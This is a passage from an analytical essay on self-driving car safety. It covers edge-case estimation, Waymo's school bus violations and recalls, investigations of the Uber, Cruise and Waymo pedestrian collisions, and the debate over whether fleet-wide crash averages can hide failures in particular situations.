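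If engineers made no repairs until the end of the test, Koopman's two cars would each have about 1,000 surprises in a billion miles, so their failure counts would not distinguish them. But one car's surprises would fall into 100 kinds, nearly all seen several times, while the other's would fall into about 995 kinds, of which about 990 appeared only once. For the second car, the formula gives 990 surprises of unseen kinds per billion miles, or one in 1.01 million miles, which matches Koopman's figure. The same principle explains why the share of once-seen examples in Feldman's data matched the chance that the next example would be something new.

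If a developer repairs each kind of failure as soon as it appears, the count of kinds seen only once becomes too high, because a repaired kind can't appear again and stays on the list as seen once. The developer should instead count the new kinds found in the most recent stretch of driving. If 20 million miles with a fixed version of the software produce ten previously unrecorded kinds of failure, new kinds are still appearing about once every two million miles.

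The estimate also depends on how finely engineers divide failures into kinds. If they use categories as narrow as "a rider in dark clothing lying in the left lane in rain", almost every kind will appear only once and the tail will look endless, whereas few kinds will appear only once if the categories are as broad as "a person in the road". For this purpose, the most useful rule is to group two failures together if one repair would prevent both, although engineers may not know whether it would until they have tried it.

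The formula doesn't account for severity, and it assumes that future driving resembles past driving. A fleet that no longer encounters unfamiliar situations in Phoenix could still encounter them in its first snowy winter.

### How far one repair reaches

Koopman doubts that developers can ever fix every edge case. He writes that the number is infinite in practical terms, because good driving depends on local habits and events as well as on what the cameras can see. His examples include chairs that residents use to reserve parking spaces and students running across a busy road minutes before class. He asks only that developers catch enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, and he thinks that is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all.

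Mobileye is betting that the classes of failure that matter are few enough to manage. Its scenario boosting can make a car safe only if developers can identify most of them.

Koopman mostly counts situations, while Mobileye counts classes of situations, so their positions are closer than they appear. Suppose the 100,000 kinds of surprise in Koopman's second example belong to 100 classes of 1,000 each, and one repair fixes a whole class. Each class would then appear once in 100 million miles, as in his first example, and a billion miles of testing would expose nearly all of them. If each repair fixed only the situation that prompted it, the ceiling would remain.

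*Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* accepts that generalising from recorded driving to broader classes of unusual situation will help. It says cars will also need to detect when a situation is new, so that they can stay safe without having been trained for it.

Engineers can also find hazards sooner by treating close calls as failures. Koopman wants developers to fix an edge case the first time they see it, even if nobody was hurt. Suppose each of his 100,000 kinds of surprise produced 100 harmless warnings for every unsafe event. A billion miles of driving would then expose 63% of the kinds instead of 1%, and successful repairs would reduce the rate to one surprise in 2.7 million miles. That is a large improvement, but engineers would have to recognise the warnings and make about 63,000 repairs.

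Two sets of figures would do much to settle the disagreement. The first is the number of new classes of dangerous failure per million miles, counted over several years with a consistent rule for grouping failures. If it falls steadily, engineers are running out of new classes to find. The second is the failure rate in each repaired class before and after the repair, measured in situations that engineers did not use to make the repair. Mobileye's announcements of scenario boosting include neither. Waymo's crash record cannot replace these figures, because its explanation is unclear. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes has stayed at about 82% over the latest 100 million miles, which could reflect a limit to what repairing failures one at a time can achieve, but could also reflect crashes that other drivers cause and no repair to a Waymo would prevent.

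### The school bus violations

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm when children are getting on or off, and drivers generally have to stop. Engineers didn't need a test fleet to discover this hazard, so Waymo's trouble with it is evidence about whether a repair works once engineers know what to repair, which is the other half of drive/fail/fix.

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator inside came out of a side street in Atlanta and approached the right side of a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency considered it very likely that similar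 incidents had already happened.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August. The software already had a feature to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, including buses, and it had caused no known problem of this kind. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, which made the existing feature dangerous. A car that had stopped for a school bus could now calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off to make room.

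Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. They sent a correction to all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

The Austin school district had counted more violations. Austin ISD's letter to Waymo of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), listed 19 since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove past a stopped bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo wrote that updates were in place. Some of the cars in those five cases may not have had the correction yet, because Waymo was still sending it out.

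The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law. Four days later, NHTSA asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at those times and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo agreed to a recall but not to the pause, saying it believed its recent fixes were sufficient (Axios, 2025, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*). The recall filing of 10 December covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software.

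The district and Waymo also tried to solve the problem with more data. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Waymo collected data on the district's buses in December, apparently to help its cars recognise them. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo described this as a joint exercise covering various light patterns and conditions, and said its performance had materially improved since the software update.

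The violations continued. Pickford, an assistant chief in the district's police, told the Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". In March 2026, Wired concluded in *A School District Tried to Help Train Waymos to Stop for School Buses* that the exercise hadn't worked. Koopman cites that article as evidence that training on an edge case may fail to fix it. He suspects that end-to-end learning makes bad habits hard to remove, though he calls this speculation. Waymo gave a more specific cause for the autumn violations in its recall filing.

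One violation in January had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up children. The car then queried a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. There was no crash, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

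On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to review whether the recall had fixed the problem. The agency says most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished updating its cars. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), Atlanta's schools had recorded six violations and Austin's had recorded 19. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March.

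### Did the repair fail?

Most incidents came after the fix, but the fix may still have made them less frequent. Waymo deployed the faulty release widely in mid-September 2025 and finished correcting it two months later. The period after the correction is much longer, so it could contain most of the incidents even at a lower rate.

Austin's figures are too small to show whether the correction reduced violations. The district's count of violations rose from 19 on 20 November to 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Those eight weeks included roughly five weeks of school. At the earlier average of 1.5 violations a week, five school weeks would have brought seven or eight, but even if the rate had not changed, there would be about a one-in-four chance of seeing five or fewer. The correction may have helped,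 but it did not end the violations.

A better measure would be violations per bus encountered. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had met a stopped school bus. That number would show whether violations fell because the software improved or because the cars met fewer buses. It would also allow a fair comparison with human drivers, who break this law too. But Bot Mutiny notes that NHTSA has kept even the total number of incidents confidential. Some violations may also have gone unrecorded, since many places have no cameras on their buses, as Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*.

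"Passing a school bus" also turned out to be more than one failure, although anyone counting hazards by name would have listed one and expected one repair to be enough. In the autumn, the software could prioritize clearing the way for a bus over staying stopped. On 12 January, the car stopped and requested help from a person, who gave it the wrong answer. Even a perfect correction to the software's priorities might not have prevented the January violation. More data on the buses' lights might have helped in that case, because the car might not have needed a person's answer if it had identified the signals with enough confidence.

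Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March is the best evidence that its later changes worked. There were about 20 weeks of school between then and the November query. By the zero-failure rule, having no citations over that period would put the weekly rate below 0.15 with 95% confidence, a tenth of what Austin alone recorded in autumn 2025. This comparison assumes that the cars met as many buses as before and that cameras and police caught violations equally often. It also counts only citations, and the earliest violation in Waymo's recall filing never led to one. NHTSA's finding and Waymo's reply can both be true if most of the later incidents happened between November and March.

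### The time it takes to check a repair

If the repair did hold, it took several attempts over about four months. Waymo could make those attempts that quickly because its cars meet school buses often, so each failed attempt became obvious within weeks. Engineers get much less feedback on rare hazards. If a hazard causes a failure once in 100 million miles, Waymo would have to drive 300 million miles without another failure to show with 95% confidence that a repair had reduced the rate at all. At its 2026 pace, that would take 18 months, and the company would release new software several times before then. For a hazard in Koopman's second example, the same test would take 300 billion miles.

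Engineers therefore have to check most repairs for rare failures on closed tracks or in simulation, which works if they have understood the cause. A simulation of the autumn fault would have confirmed that a car no longer moved off to make way for a bus, but it wouldn't have shown that a remote assistant might misread the bus's lights unless the test included the assistant.

While engineers look for a repair that works, a company can restrict where and when its cars drive, as Waymo did for two other faults in 2026. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars could slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads without stopping. By 20 April, the company had tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps, but NHTSA listed the permanent remedy as still in development. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars could also enter a closed freeway construction zone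 and keep driving at speed, so the company restricted freeway driving while it worked on software to detect the zones. The Austin district had asked for a similar precaution when it demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road at school bus hours until the repair was shown to work.

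## Whether scarce training data is the cause when an automated car hits a pedestrian

A repair can only work if it deals with the cause. If a car hits someone because its models trained on too few similar scenes, more examples should help. They may not help if a design rule leaves the situation out or the car is going too fast to stop. Anyone using Koopman's broad definition of an edge case would attribute all three failures to scarce data.

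Three collisions are documented well enough to separate the causes. For each, we can ask whether more training examples alone would have prevented the harm, and whether some other change would have prevented it without more examples. The answer to both can be yes, because a serious collision usually requires several failures.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing from left to right, where there was no crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo with a safety operator in the driver's seat, first detected her from about 107 metres away. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

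| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
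| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it had no record of her moving sideways. When the classification stayed the same, the software based its prediction partly on how objects of that class usually move, and vehicles and bicycles usually travel along their lane. It therefore took more than four seconds to predict that the woman, who was walking steadily across the road, would be in the car's way.

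Uber's design also made no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB gives this as the reason the software never classified her as a pedestrian, but it also says that identifying objects is challenging for any automated driving system. Scarce data may have contributed, since a model trained on more people pushing bicycles at night might have classified her as a pedestrian early and kept that classification. The software could then have predicted from her movement that she was crossing.

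But Uber could have fixed the prediction without new training examples. If the software had kept the pedestrian's earlier positions, it would have had a record of something moving steadily towards the car's lane, whatever label it gave her. People crossing outside crosswalks were also not rare in Uber's testing. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators said they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training included practice with motorised dummies. The city later counted 66 pedestrians in one day on about 150 metres of the road, although a nearby musical event probably raised the number.

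The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but the car did not brake hard. Uber treated any situation that called for braking harder than 0.71 g as an emergency. In an emergency, the software held off braking for one second, in case the alarm was false or the operator took over. After that, it would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

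Uber had added the delay because it reasonably worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. But braking at once would probably have saved her life. The car was about 22 metres from her when the delay began. Braking at 0.92 g, the deceleration police calculated for that car on that road, it would have needed about 21 metres to stop. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit her, but at low speed.

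She was also still walking, so any slowing gave her more time to get clear. Uber had switched off the car's original emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo simulated how that braking would have performed, assuming perfect sensors, and found that it would have started 1.4 seconds before impact. Across 20 variations of her movement, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

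Uber relied on the operator to catch what the software missed. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. It also blamed Uber's weak supervision. The company had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier and rarely reviewed the video from its driver-facing cameras. People are very poor at watching for failures in a system that seldom fails, so better software can make a human backup less dependable.

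After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's position history and allow for people crossing anywhere. It removed the braking delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on, and put a second person back in the car. In a simulation of the crash, the updated software classified the woman correctly at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. The simulation can't show how much each change contributed, because classification improved at the same time as everything else. Uber also cut its top testing speed from 45 to 25 mph, which reduces a car's stopping distance to about a third.

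### San Francisco, 2023

Scarce data is a more plausible cause of the Cruise collision, because few recordings of ordinary driving would contain anything like it. On the night of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. Both cars moved off when it turned green, and a woman began crossing against the signal on the far side of the junction.

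Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes of the crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Exponent's findings with those of a separate legal review into one timeline, in which negative times are before the robotaxi hit the woman.

| Seconds | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | The woman enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
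| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software orders braking and steering |
| 0 | 18.6 | The robotaxi hits her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | Up to 7.7 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good |

The robotaxi accelerated towards the crosswalk because its software predicted that the woman would be out of its lane in time, and she was. Oncoming traffic then stopped her in front of the Nissan. The software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that one might hit the other. After the Nissan hit her, the software could not track her consistently, and it eventually braked for an obstacle it could not identify.

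Exponent found that the robotaxi could have avoided the first impact completely by braking as soon as the pedestrian entered its lane, even allowing for the brakes' response time. The car issued the command to brake about half a second later. NHTSA (2025) wrote that Cruise's car took avoiding action but could not avoid the collision, which is consistent with Exponent's finding if the action came too late.

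A lower speed would also have helped. If the car had stayed at 13.5 mph after the pedestrian left its lane, it would have been roughly twice as far from her when she reappeared and would have needed about half the distance to stop. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other steps to protect them, and Koopman thinks the robotaxi may have broken this law.

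The dragging had a different cause. The software classified the collision as a side impact and pulled the car over, when it should have stayed where it was. According to Carrier Management (2024), Exponent found that the software incorrectly determined where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was. The car's body partly blocked the laser scanners' view of her. A side camera captured her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them.

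Scarce data could plausibly explain much of that. According to NHTSA, Cruise's records included 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians but only five collisions. Five collisions would be very few examples from which to learn how a person looks to a car's sensors after an impact. Cruise's chief executive called the crash an "edge case" when he justified keeping the rest of the fleet on the road. Part of the sequence happened again in the 2026 Dallas crash involving a Waymo.

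But the injury from the dragging also depended on a decision about what a car should do when it does not know what it has hit. The robotaxi started moving again a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Requiring the car to stay still after hitting anything that might be a person, until someone has checked, would have prevented the dragging without better recognition. The same rule would cover a fallen cyclist or a child under the bumper without separate training examples of each.

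Cruise recalled 950 vehicles on 7 November, five weeks after the collision, and stated that its updated software would have kept the car stationary. Engineers could not have collected many similar collisions from the road in that time, although they could have simulated them. The recall concerned only what the car did after a collision, so it did not address the late braking.

A car that stays put can block traffic or an ambulance. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move away quickly. He would accept a short wait for remote assistance after a collision, even if it delayed traffic.

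Monitoring did limit the harm. The woman's body made a wheel slip, and the software detected the abnormal motion and stopped the car after it had dragged her about 6 metres. The planned manoeuvre could have continued for up to 30 metres. This simple check on whether the car was moving as expected worked even though the software had not recognised that a person was underneath.

Exponent was working for Cruise and redacted parts of its report, and Koopman advises assuming that the report shows the company in the best possible light. Its findings against Cruise, such as the missed chance to brake, are therefore the most credible. Regulators also had trouble getting the full story. California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. The legal review that Cruise (2024) filed with another state regulator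 found that Cruise employees had meant to show officials a full video but did not mention the dragging. Internet problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly.

### Santa Monica, 2026

In the most recent of the three cases, the car recognised the danger and braked hard but still hit a child. On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo was driving near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, past five cars that were facing the other way and waiting at a stop sign. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last car and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV in front. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the Waymo was travelling at 17 mph before it braked, and the area near its front-right headlight hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

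The preliminary findings don't include an impact speed. Waymo said the car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. By the company's estimate, a car with a person at the wheel would still have been going 14 mph when it struck her (The Washington Times, 2026). Waymo based this claim on a peer-reviewed model of a fully attentive driver, according to TechSpot.

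The claim is easier to judge with the standard formula for braking:

impact speed² = starting speed² − 2 × deceleration × braking distance

Suppose both drivers start at 17 mph and brake at 0.8 g. The Waymo would have started braking about 3.2 metres before the impact and the human about 1.2 metres before it. A car at 17 mph covers the 2-metre difference in about a quarter of a second, and a computer could quite plausibly react that much sooner than an alert person. The benefit is large because an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph.

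However, the comparison puts the human in the same situation, presumably at the same speed. A careful driver might have passed a line of cars outside a school more slowly, and a distracted one might not have braked at all. Waymo's model can therefore be used to judge how well the car reacted, but not whether 17 mph was an appropriate speed.

If Waymo's figures are right, then by the same formula the car needed less than half a metre more to stop. With the same braking over the same distance, a car going slightly slower when it began to brake, below about 16 mph, would have stopped before reaching her.

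The limit where the girl crossed was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended about 12 metres earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) infers that the car had probably been speeding moments before. That is possible, but the NTSB has not said so. A car leaving the zone at 15 mph could reach 17 mph within a few metres under ordinary acceleration.

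A shortage of training examples of children is a weak explanation for this case. Waymo says its car detected the girl and braked, and training on more scenes like this one would not have made her visible to its cameras while an SUV blocked their view. Schmidt and colleagues propose slowing down before a child can emerge from behind parked cars, which fits this case well.

Data could still affect a car's speed. In most recordings of people driving past a school at 17 mph, nothing bad happens. A model trained to imitate those drivers would learn to do the same, and more such recordings would reinforce it. Training could teach it to slow down by giving extra weight to the harm in the few bad cases, or by including simulations of children stepping out from between cars. A speed rule would be simpler. Passing 200 metres of school traffic at 10 mph instead of 17 would add about 18 seconds to a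 trip.

NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation five days after the collision to determine whether the car used appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby. The agency is also examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools, including whether they keep to speed limits. That investigation appears to still be open. The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* page lists the collision as an ongoing case, and the board has not yet determined a probable cause. Either agency could still find a cause that the preliminary facts do not show.

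### How far these cases support the claim about data

Scarce training data plausibly contributed to the San Francisco collision and may have contributed to the one in Tempe, but there is little sign that it did in Santa Monica. In all three cases, changing a rule about tracking, braking, moving or speed could have prevented much or all of the harm without new examples of the situation. This is a reason not to make adding data the default response when an automated car hits a pedestrian.

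Supporters of end-to-end models could reasonably blame the Tempe crash on hand-written rules. A model that learned to drive from recordings would have no written list of places where people may cross, and might have learned from Uber's 50,000 trips that people cross anywhere. But it would also have to learn from examples what to do after running someone over, unless engineers added a rule for it. As companies replace rules with learning, they may therefore have fewer failures like Uber's and more caused by scarce data.

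These three cases also can't show how often scarce data causes such collisions. They attracted investigations because they were serious or involved a child near a school, and they involved three companies at different stages of development. Even if three collisions were drawn at random and scarce data had caused none of them, the true share could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.63)³ is about 0.05.

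To estimate how often scarce training data is the cause, researchers would need a much larger set of incidents, including near misses, and would have to judge the causes of each by the same method. Cruise's 1,113 reports of pedestrian conflicts could have provided such a set. NHTSA used them to count collisions and injuries, and closed its investigation after Cruise had issued a recall and stopped operating.

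## Whether a good average record is enough

After a car has hurt someone, its maker can fix the fault and still point to the fleet's overall record. In Axios' *What Waymo's future in Austin may look like* (2026), Waymo's Shweta Shrivastava answers complaints by citing the company's overall record. She says that city officials sometimes hear about the cars through a social media post about something that went wrong, but that the "aggregate safety performance" shows the cars make the roads safer.

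Waymo's crash record supports her, but over the same period its cars also drove past stopped school buses for months. We can't determine from more mileage whether the crash record makes up for those failures. That depends on whether a system that does less harm than people overall can still be unacceptable because it keeps failing in the same rare situation.

### The case for counting lives

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, thinks Waymo's average record is clear enough to make expanding such services a public health duty. In a New York Times essay quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, he compares the situation to a medical trial, which researchers stop early when a treatment works so well that "it would be unethical to continue giving anyone a placebo". More than 39,000 Americans had died in crashes the year before. According to Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous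 vehicles as public health issue* (2026), he and another doctor, Eric Topol, organised an open letter in May 2026 urging governments to remove obstacles to these services, and 18 other clinicians initially signed it.

In NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), an interviewer asked Slotkin about the school bus violations. He called them serious, but said that human drivers illegally pass school buses hundreds of thousands of times a year and that a robot's mistake "can be rapidly remedied with a software update". He argued that "we accept humans being reckless as the price of mobility" but want robots to be perfect, and that the right standard lies somewhere in between. He said this in December 2025, before it was clear that Waymo's fix would take several attempts.

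A hypothetical example illustrates his argument about delay. Suppose automated cars had half the human death rate and took over a tenth of American driving. They would prevent about 1,950 of the country's 39,000 road deaths each year. Suppose they also had a repeatable fault that killed 50 people a year. Keeping every automated car off the road for a year while engineers fixed the fault would prevent those 50 deaths, but about 1,950 other people would die.

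However, a company can usually restrict its fleet without stopping it entirely. If the fault occurred on only 1% of trips, the company could leave those trips to human drivers. It would give up about 20 of the lives saved but prevent the 50 deaths. Counting lives is therefore a good reason not to stop a whole fleet over one rare fault, but it can also be a reason to restrict the fleet where the fault occurs. Doctors similarly withhold a drug that helps most patients from those it is known to harm.

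### When fewer deaths may not be enough

In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Philip Koopman uses a thought experiment to answer the argument that autonomous cars are safe enough if they save lives overall. In it, every American car becomes autonomous overnight, and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children in marked school crosswalks, hit by speeding cars that have run a red light. Koopman stresses that he doesn't expect this to happen. He thinks the public would reject such cars, with good reason, even though 30,000 fewer people would die a year.

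The example is persuasive partly because it combines several objections, some stronger than others. One is that the deaths are foreseeable. After the first few, everyone knows how the next child will die, and engineers know what to repair. The cars cause 30,000 fewer deaths than human drivers would, but 10,000 more than the same cars would after a repair. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths should make both comparisons. The two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to, provided a repair is possible and the company doesn't use its good average as a reason to delay it.

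A system can reduce total deaths while moving risk from one group to another. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, quote an example from the researcher Noah Goodall in which automated cars kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. That is 900 fewer deaths overall, but the additional pedestrians killed never chose to ride in an automated car and may gain nothing from the technology. A European Commission report they cite recommends that no category of road user should face more harm, even if the total falls.

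Someone who defends judging by the average can reply that pedestrians never agreed to the risk from human drivers either, and that refusing the trade would mean 900 more deaths. Crash data cannot settle that disagreement, because it concerns whether making one person safer can justify making another less safe. Waymo has not yet had to face this question, since its record shows fewer injuries to both pedestrians and occupants.

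Koopman and Widen argue from the law that a good record does not excuse negligence in a particular case. A driver with a perfect 40-year record is still guilty if he runs a red light while drunk and causes a crash. Someone who has saved a thousand lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want computer drivers to meet the same standard, with the manufacturer responsible for each case.

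It's awkward to compare a fleet with a single driver, though, because a person who drives 10,000 miles a year would take 400 years to cover what Waymo's fleet covers in a week. Even an excellent fleet will therefore commit more offences than any one human. Koopman acknowledges that it's hard to decide how licence points should apply to thousands of cars that in effect share one driver.

He also counts dangerous behaviour that injures nobody, such as driving past a stopped school bus or blocking a fire engine. A calculation supports including it. If one illegal pass in every hundred hit a child, there would be a 79% chance that 24 passes, the number Austin's schools had counted by mid-January, would hit no one, so an injury count would probably miss the problem.

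Koopman proposes replacing the single average with a set of minimum standards, all of which a car must meet. Among other things, it must do no more harm overall than comparable human-driven cars, put no identifiable group at substantially greater risk, and obey traffic rules unless there is a good reason not to. Once a car meets all the standards, he sees no reason to wait for perfection.

This avoids weighing red-light violations against lives saved, but someone still has to choose the groups. If regulators test 20 groups at the usual 5% level, a car that is exactly as safe as human drivers for every group has about a 64% chance of looking significantly different for at least one (assuming the tests are independent). A small group's record may also reveal little, as with the IIHS study's finding on cyclists, which was based on three crashes. Regulators would have to name the most important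 groups in advance and accept that some answers will take years.

### What an average can hide

A minimum standard for a group protects it only if someone measures that group separately. Medical imaging has a well-documented example of what happens when no one does. In a pneumothorax, air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. The condition can be fatal if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

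In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) tested a model trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

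| Pneumothorax images | Share of cases | AUC | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 | 60% |

The overall AUC was 0.87, in line with earlier published results. The three figures probably used somewhat different comparison images, since the overall AUC would otherwise have been 0.91. The model seems to have learned partly to recognise the drains used in treatment, so it was better at finding patients whom doctors had already treated than those still in danger. Nobody had labelled the drains beforehand. A radiologist noticed the problem by looking through the cases the model had missed.

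Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this hidden stratification. A label such as "pneumothorax" covers several kinds of case, and the largest kind can dominate the overall score. They found a milder version in a hip-fracture model that detected 98.1% of fractures overall but only 91.1% of those in the cervical subgroup, which made up 13% of the total. That subgroup accounted for about seven of the model's roughly twelve misses.

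Rarity alone didn't determine which subgroups had poor results. In a third collection, of limb X-rays, images showing metal implants and other hardware made up only 11% of the abnormal cases, but the model did better on them than on the whole collection because hardware is easy to see. It did worst on degenerative joint disease, which was far more common and, according to the researchers, seldom urgent. Weak subgroups, like rare driving scenes, therefore need to be judged by how much harm the failures do.

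The researchers also tried to find the groups where the model did poorly automatically, by clustering images that the model represented in similar ways. This worked quite well for pneumothorax. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the cluster with the most errors and 84% of those in the cluster with the fewest. For the limb X-rays, they found no useful difference.

*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that the standard check, which breaks results down by recorded patient attributes, cannot reveal failures caused by image features that no one recorded. According to *Beyond Metadata* (2026), the failures that matter to patients don't always follow the categories developers have available. Crash statistics have the same limitation. A fleet operator can publish separate figures for pedestrians and cyclists because police reports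 identify them, but not for people partly hidden by a barrier unless someone records that detail.

Scores for driving software can also hide dangerous choices. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced FluidTest, a test that compares a planned path with the one an expert driver took. Annotators decide whether the planned path adds any danger that the expert's path didn't have. The team sorts those dangers into 32 types based on California's official driver handbook. AI agents check each type, and people review the cases the agents can't settle.

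The team tested three planners on 151 difficult scenes from Waymo's public data. One, Poutine, uses a vision-language model and was the team's own reconstruction of a published system. Another, VMA, was an in-house planner.

| Planner | Average distance from the expert's path | Scenes with any added threat | Scenes with an added collision threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poutine | 2.44 m | 65% | 17% |
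| VMA | 2.46 m | 53% | 16% |
| RAP | 2.62 m | 51% | 9% |

The planner that stayed closest to the expert's path added threats most often. Distance from that path doesn't account for direction, so drifting half a metre towards a cyclist scores the same as drifting half a metre away. Waymo's data includes a score based on how human raters judged sample paths, but 40% of the highest-scoring tenth of planned paths still contained an added threat.

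These percentages are not crash rates. The scenes were hard by design, the annotators were told to flag any plausible danger, and the most common type of threat was poor-quality driving, not a likely collision. Three planners are also too few to show that accuracy and safety generally diverge.

Sun and colleagues also claim that FluidTest is better at identifying scenes that are hard for every planner, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The threatening scenes for Poutine and RAP overlapped by 73%, compared with 56% for the tenth of scenes where each planner strayed furthest from the expert. However, the threatening sets were larger, and larger sets overlap more by chance. Two random sets of their size would overlap by about 40%, and two random tenths by about 5%. The evidence that average distance misses dangerous choices is much stronger.

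An average can hide whether the software makes driving safer. Koopman and Widen describe one way this can happen, which they call a risk subsidy. Suppose ordinary cars, which are mostly old, have 100 crashes over some distance. Over the same distance, new cars with automatic emergency braking have 60 crashes when people drive them and 90 when the computer does. The automated cars have 10% fewer crashes than ordinary traffic, but 50% more than the same new cars driven by people. These numbers are invented, but Koopman and Widen cite an analysis by Goodall that estimated 11% more crashes with one driver-assistance feature on than off. Comparing automated cars with equally modern human-driven ones would show whether the automation itself reduces crashes.

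### One driver in thousands of cars

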